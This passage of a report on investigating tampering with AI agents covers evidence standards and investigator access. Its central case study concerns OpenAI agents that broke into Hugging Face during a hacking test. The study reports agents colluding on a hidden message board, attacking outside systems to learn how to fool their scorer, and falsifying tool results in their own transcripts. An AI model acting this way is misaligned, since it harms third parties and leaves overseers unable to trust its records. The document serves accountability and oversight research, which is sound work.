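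The company's own records can supply part of each ratio. If 10% of its harmless changes bypassed review, and the investigator thinks half of saboteurs would bypass it, the ratio is 5. The company can count the 10%, but the half is mostly guesswork because there are so few known saboteurs to study. Nobody has reliable figures for the starting odds. If they were 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, the corrected evidence would give a 2.5% chance of sabotage instead of 22%. It's better to report a range of results than to present 22% as a measurement.

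### From an account to a person

Even strong evidence that a change was deliberate may not show who made it. Logs record accounts rather than people, and a thief may have used a stolen password or token, as in the Amazon Q case. Even without a theft, the account's owner may not be responsible:

- Somebody else may have used an unlocked computer.
- Several employees may share the account, or an automated program may use it.
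- An AI coding agent may have made the edit with its user's permissions.
- The account's owner may have made the edit for somebody else without knowing its purpose.

Investigators can narrow the possibilities with records from separate systems, such as the device that confirmed the login, the network address, building entry records and messages sent at the time. But if someone has taken control of an employee's laptop, the device and network address may both match the employee's. Interviews can help when someone else requested the edit, since the person who made it may be able to explain who asked for it and what reason they gave.

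In the illustration, 22% is only the probability that the alteration was deliberate. If the investigator is also 70% sure that, given a deliberate alteration, the account's owner made it and intended harm, the probability that the owner is guilty is 0.22 × 0.7, or about 15%.

### Stopping the agent and accusing someone

A 15% chance of guilt is far too low for an accusation, but the operator may still have good reason to stop the agent. The two decisions have different costs. If C is the cost of stopping a safe agent and L is the loss from leaving a dangerous one running, it makes sense to stop when the chance of danger is above

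C / (C + L).

Suppose an unnecessary pause would cost $10,000 and a further incident $190,000. The threshold for pausing is then 10,000/(10,000 + 190,000), or 5%. If wrongly accusing someone is 19 times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty person, the threshold for an accusation is 95%.

The operator also has less to prove, because the chance that the agent may cause more harm is enough to justify a pause, whether the reason is sabotage, a configuration error or a side effect of training. OpenAI began to restore the earlier GPT-4o while still working out what had gone wrong. A company that writes software for Tibetan or Uyghur groups could choose another model, or test DeepSeek-R1's code on its own tasks as CrowdStrike advises, without deciding whether anyone in China intended the flaws.

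The company can suspend the account that made the change and replace its passwords on fairly weak evidence, because this also protects an honest employee whose credentials somebody has stolen. It should describe these steps as a precaution and give the employee a chance to explain the records before it draws any conclusion about intent.

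## Who can investigate, and with what access

The company that developed an agent usually holds nearly all the evidence about it, including the weights, training data and logs, and employs the people who remember what happened. If somebody altered the agent on purpose, that person may work there too. A company can keep a suspected engineer away from an inquiry, but a suspected executive may be choosing the investigators and approving what they publish. Even a company with no guilty staff has reason to prefer some conclusions, since a finding of sabotage or carelessness can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

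A company's own findings are useful because its staff know the systems best and can start at once, but those findings are hard to check. When xAI investigated itself in 2025, for example, outsiders couldn't test its claim that the edit to Grok's prompt was unauthorised.

### What each method requires

| Method | What an outside investigator needs | What outsiders can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
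| Reading the change history | Version history, deployment records and access logs | That the behaviour changed, and roughly when |
| Replaying the task | The exact weights, prompt, scaffold and saved inputs | Whether the version now on sale does the same thing |
| Comparing two versions | Both sets of weights | How their answers differ, if the supplier still offers the old version |
| Testing the suspect model alone | The weights, for probes and most trigger searches | That a harmful behaviour exists, if they happen to find it |
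| Tracing the behaviour to training | Data, reward code, checkpoints and their order | Very little, unless the data are public |
| Establishing intent | Interviews, messages and records of comparable changes | Who benefited, which is weak evidence |

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Testers who see only a model's outputs can't examine its parts separately, and they may miss failures that a search using the weights would find. Lamerton and Roger's later experiments support this, since their fixed prompts exposed a secret loyalty only when the auditor already knew whom the model served.

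Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and data about how the developer built the system. In a tampering case, these materials may matter more than the weights, which can contain a hidden loyalty but no record of who put it there.

If a manager may be involved, investigators should be able to interview staff without that manager or the company's lawyers in the room. Investigators also need a way to stop the company from deleting records or rebuilding systems before they arrive. An investigator invited by the company can only ask it to leave these alone, while a court or regulator may be able to order it to.

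### Four parties look at one break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and nobody has shown that a person tampered with them. The case is useful because outsiders examined the agents soon after serious harm and described their own access in detail.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July, linked the attack to its own agents the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July. Four parties then worked on different parts of the evidence.

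| Party | Relation to OpenAI | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | Its own systems and logs |
| OpenAI | Developer, and operator of the test | Its infrastructure, the agents' actions and reasoning, and their training |
| CrowdStrike | Security firm hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers | OpenAI's account of what the agents did in both companies' networks, and the effect on third parties |
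| METR and Redwood Research | Independent research organisations that OpenAI invited | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |

OpenAI writes that CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings". In a July update, OpenAI (2026) added that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the whole review. Neither is an independent investigation. A firm that works for a company's lawyers owes its duties to that company, and readers can't give the firm's approval much weight unless they know what it checked.

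The outside investigators were two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, which started on the evening of 29 July, 16 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had begun rebuilding the affected systems.

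They agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and were any not intended for release?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute? OpenAI asked for this one.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

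### How the evidence grew over three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided a copy of an improvised message board on an internal server, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

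OpenAI then invited them back a third time. This time it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more, but could not trace the last one.

They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over", because with one untraced message in 100, the true untraced share could still be as high as 4.7%. The test also starts from the message board, so it can't detect an agent that joined the attack without posting there.

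The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified the results of tool calls in their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed the fact that matters most in judging how far to trust those transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, which it didn't have to do. An investigator who suspects the company should ask for everything that fits a simple rule, rather than a selection, and check it against a second record.

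### How they established the agents' motives

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the program that would score their answers, or access to it.
- 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' transcripts.
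- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or passwords.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

When the analysts had to choose one main motive, they chose the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached a decision, so the order of events is valuable extra evidence. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of finding one another, days before the attack, so they had little need to steal them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they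 could fool it.

OpenAI puts more emphasis than the investigators do on agents trying to find or steal solutions. Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes both explanations. The order of events fits the investigators' version better, though 89 agents in 100 did mention solutions or transcripts.

These findings do not rule out a planted motive. The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans, evading security checks and helping other agents. They had no particular reason to search for signs that an agent was serving a particular person or organisation, and did not do so. Anyone investigating suspected tampering would have to add that search.

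### What the outside investigators could not check

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research prototype. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this model, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This protected the weights as evidence, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from replaying the task or looking for a backdoor.

The model's training was also off limits to the independent investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigations to include root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. In this case, only OpenAI examined the training. It reviewed millions of runs and found that cheating, and probing of systems outside the task, had become more common during training and had sometimes earned rewards. That is a plausible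 account of an accident, but it is the company's account of its own training, and OpenAI removed from the independent report some details of how it had trained and used the model.

The agents used an earlier message board until OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the replacement erased all the messages. Both statements could be true if a copy survives somewhere, so an inquiry with more authority would start by requesting that storage.

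Agents may also have tampered with the later records. By 19 July they had administrator rights over the system that held the new message board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and think it unlikely that anything important changed.

The transcripts are a more serious problem because at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 contained false tool results, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true, since a log can accurately record a false result, but an investigator who reads that log will still be misled about what the agent did.

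Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second model in the attack. These agents once missed a large amount of data, and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but say they might have missed them. Using an open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own machines, would have made the analysis more independent, though not necessarily more accurate.

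Outsiders also know little about the decisions of OpenAI's staff. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. The independent team's scope did not include the quality of OpenAI's investigation, so the company is judging its own staff on this point.

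### The disabled safeguards

The investigators confirmed that OpenAI had intentionally switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. They also checked whether the models were "helpful-only" versions, which developers train not to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one, and as far as they could tell, neither was the main model.

OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

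All this fits an approved test that went wrong. To rule out a malicious change to the setup, an investigator would also want the approval records, the settings used in the run and the full prompt. The independent team summarised the instructions, which told agents to use only one specified weakness in each target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt itself.

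### Secrecy, security and cooperation

Developers have understandable objections to giving outsiders this much access. Transcripts and training data can reveal valuable methods, and each additional person with access to the weights makes them easier to steal. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, without taking anything away, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Financial auditors read confidential accounts in much the same way.

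The Hugging Face investigation shows that this can work, but also that it limits what investigators can publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, they could describe the terms of their access and state on the cover whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it. They wrote that it had not. That statement is a good safeguard against undisclosed removals, but it depends on what the investigators saw. In a tampering case, the company could give a regulator the full version and publish the shorter one.

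Relying on a company's cooperation can also subtly influence what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

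Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that audits of leading AI companies should have different levels of assurance, from time-limited reviews to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A case with a suspect inside the company needs something close to those continuous checks. Six days on site with data the company supplies is a time-limited review, however well the investigators use the time.

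### When the customer suspects the supplier

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disputed in court whether a supplier could change a model after delivery. The government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or alter the model's behaviour during military operations that the company objected to. Anthropic denied having the access to do this.

A neutral inspector could settle much of this by finding out where the weights are stored, whose credentials can replace them or edit the system prompt, whether the machines accept updates without the department's approval, and whether the weights' hash has changed since delivery. But such an inspection can't reveal a behaviour that was in the model when it arrived, or show what the company would put into an update that the department chose to install.

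### Powers to compel an investigation

The European Commission has the broadest powers of the authorities discussed here. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If those aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do this. A secret loyalty in a widely used model could plausibly count as a systemic risk, though the Act doesn't list suspected tampering as a reason for an evaluation. It is less clear that the Commission could obtain staff messages, which are often the best evidence of intent.

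American state laws offer much less. Transformer compared three of them in July 2026:

| Law | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | The largest developers report regularly to the state on risks from internal use of their models | The reports are private, with no minimum standard |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers describe how they manage those risks | The details depend on regulations that the state may issue |
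| Illinois' SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Outside auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan | Auditors don't judge whether the plan is any good |

SB 53 comes closest to covering tampering. It requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a leading model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. A change that an executive secretly approved would arguably count as authorised, and editing a system prompt doesn't change the weights. One policy specialist quoted in Transformer thought that even the Hugging Face break-in would not be reportable under any of the three laws. California's single AI science adviser can refer a worrying report to the attorney general, but the state can't use the report to force the company to act.

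Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise mock attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing intelligence about threats, and fund research. These measures would make tampering harder to carry out and easier to detect, but none would give an investigator the right to enter a company after an incident.

Investigators may instead get some access by agreement. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* links to news that OpenAI has made a safety agreement with four firms and set out plans for external evaluators. Evaluators who already work inside a company could copy logs on the first day, before anyone rebuilds a server. In cases of suspected tampering, the agreement would need to let them copy the logs without asking the managers they may have to investigate.

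Even if investigators identify an employee who altered a model, prosecution in the United States could be difficult. The main federal computer-crime law punishes people who enter systems without permission or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for a bribe had not exceeded his access, because his job allowed him to use it. An engineer who poisons training data that he has permission to edit could make a similar argument. Prosecutors might instead use the part of the law about intentional damage, but they would have to persuade a court that the engineer had no authority to cause the damage and that a model that still runs normally counts as damaged.
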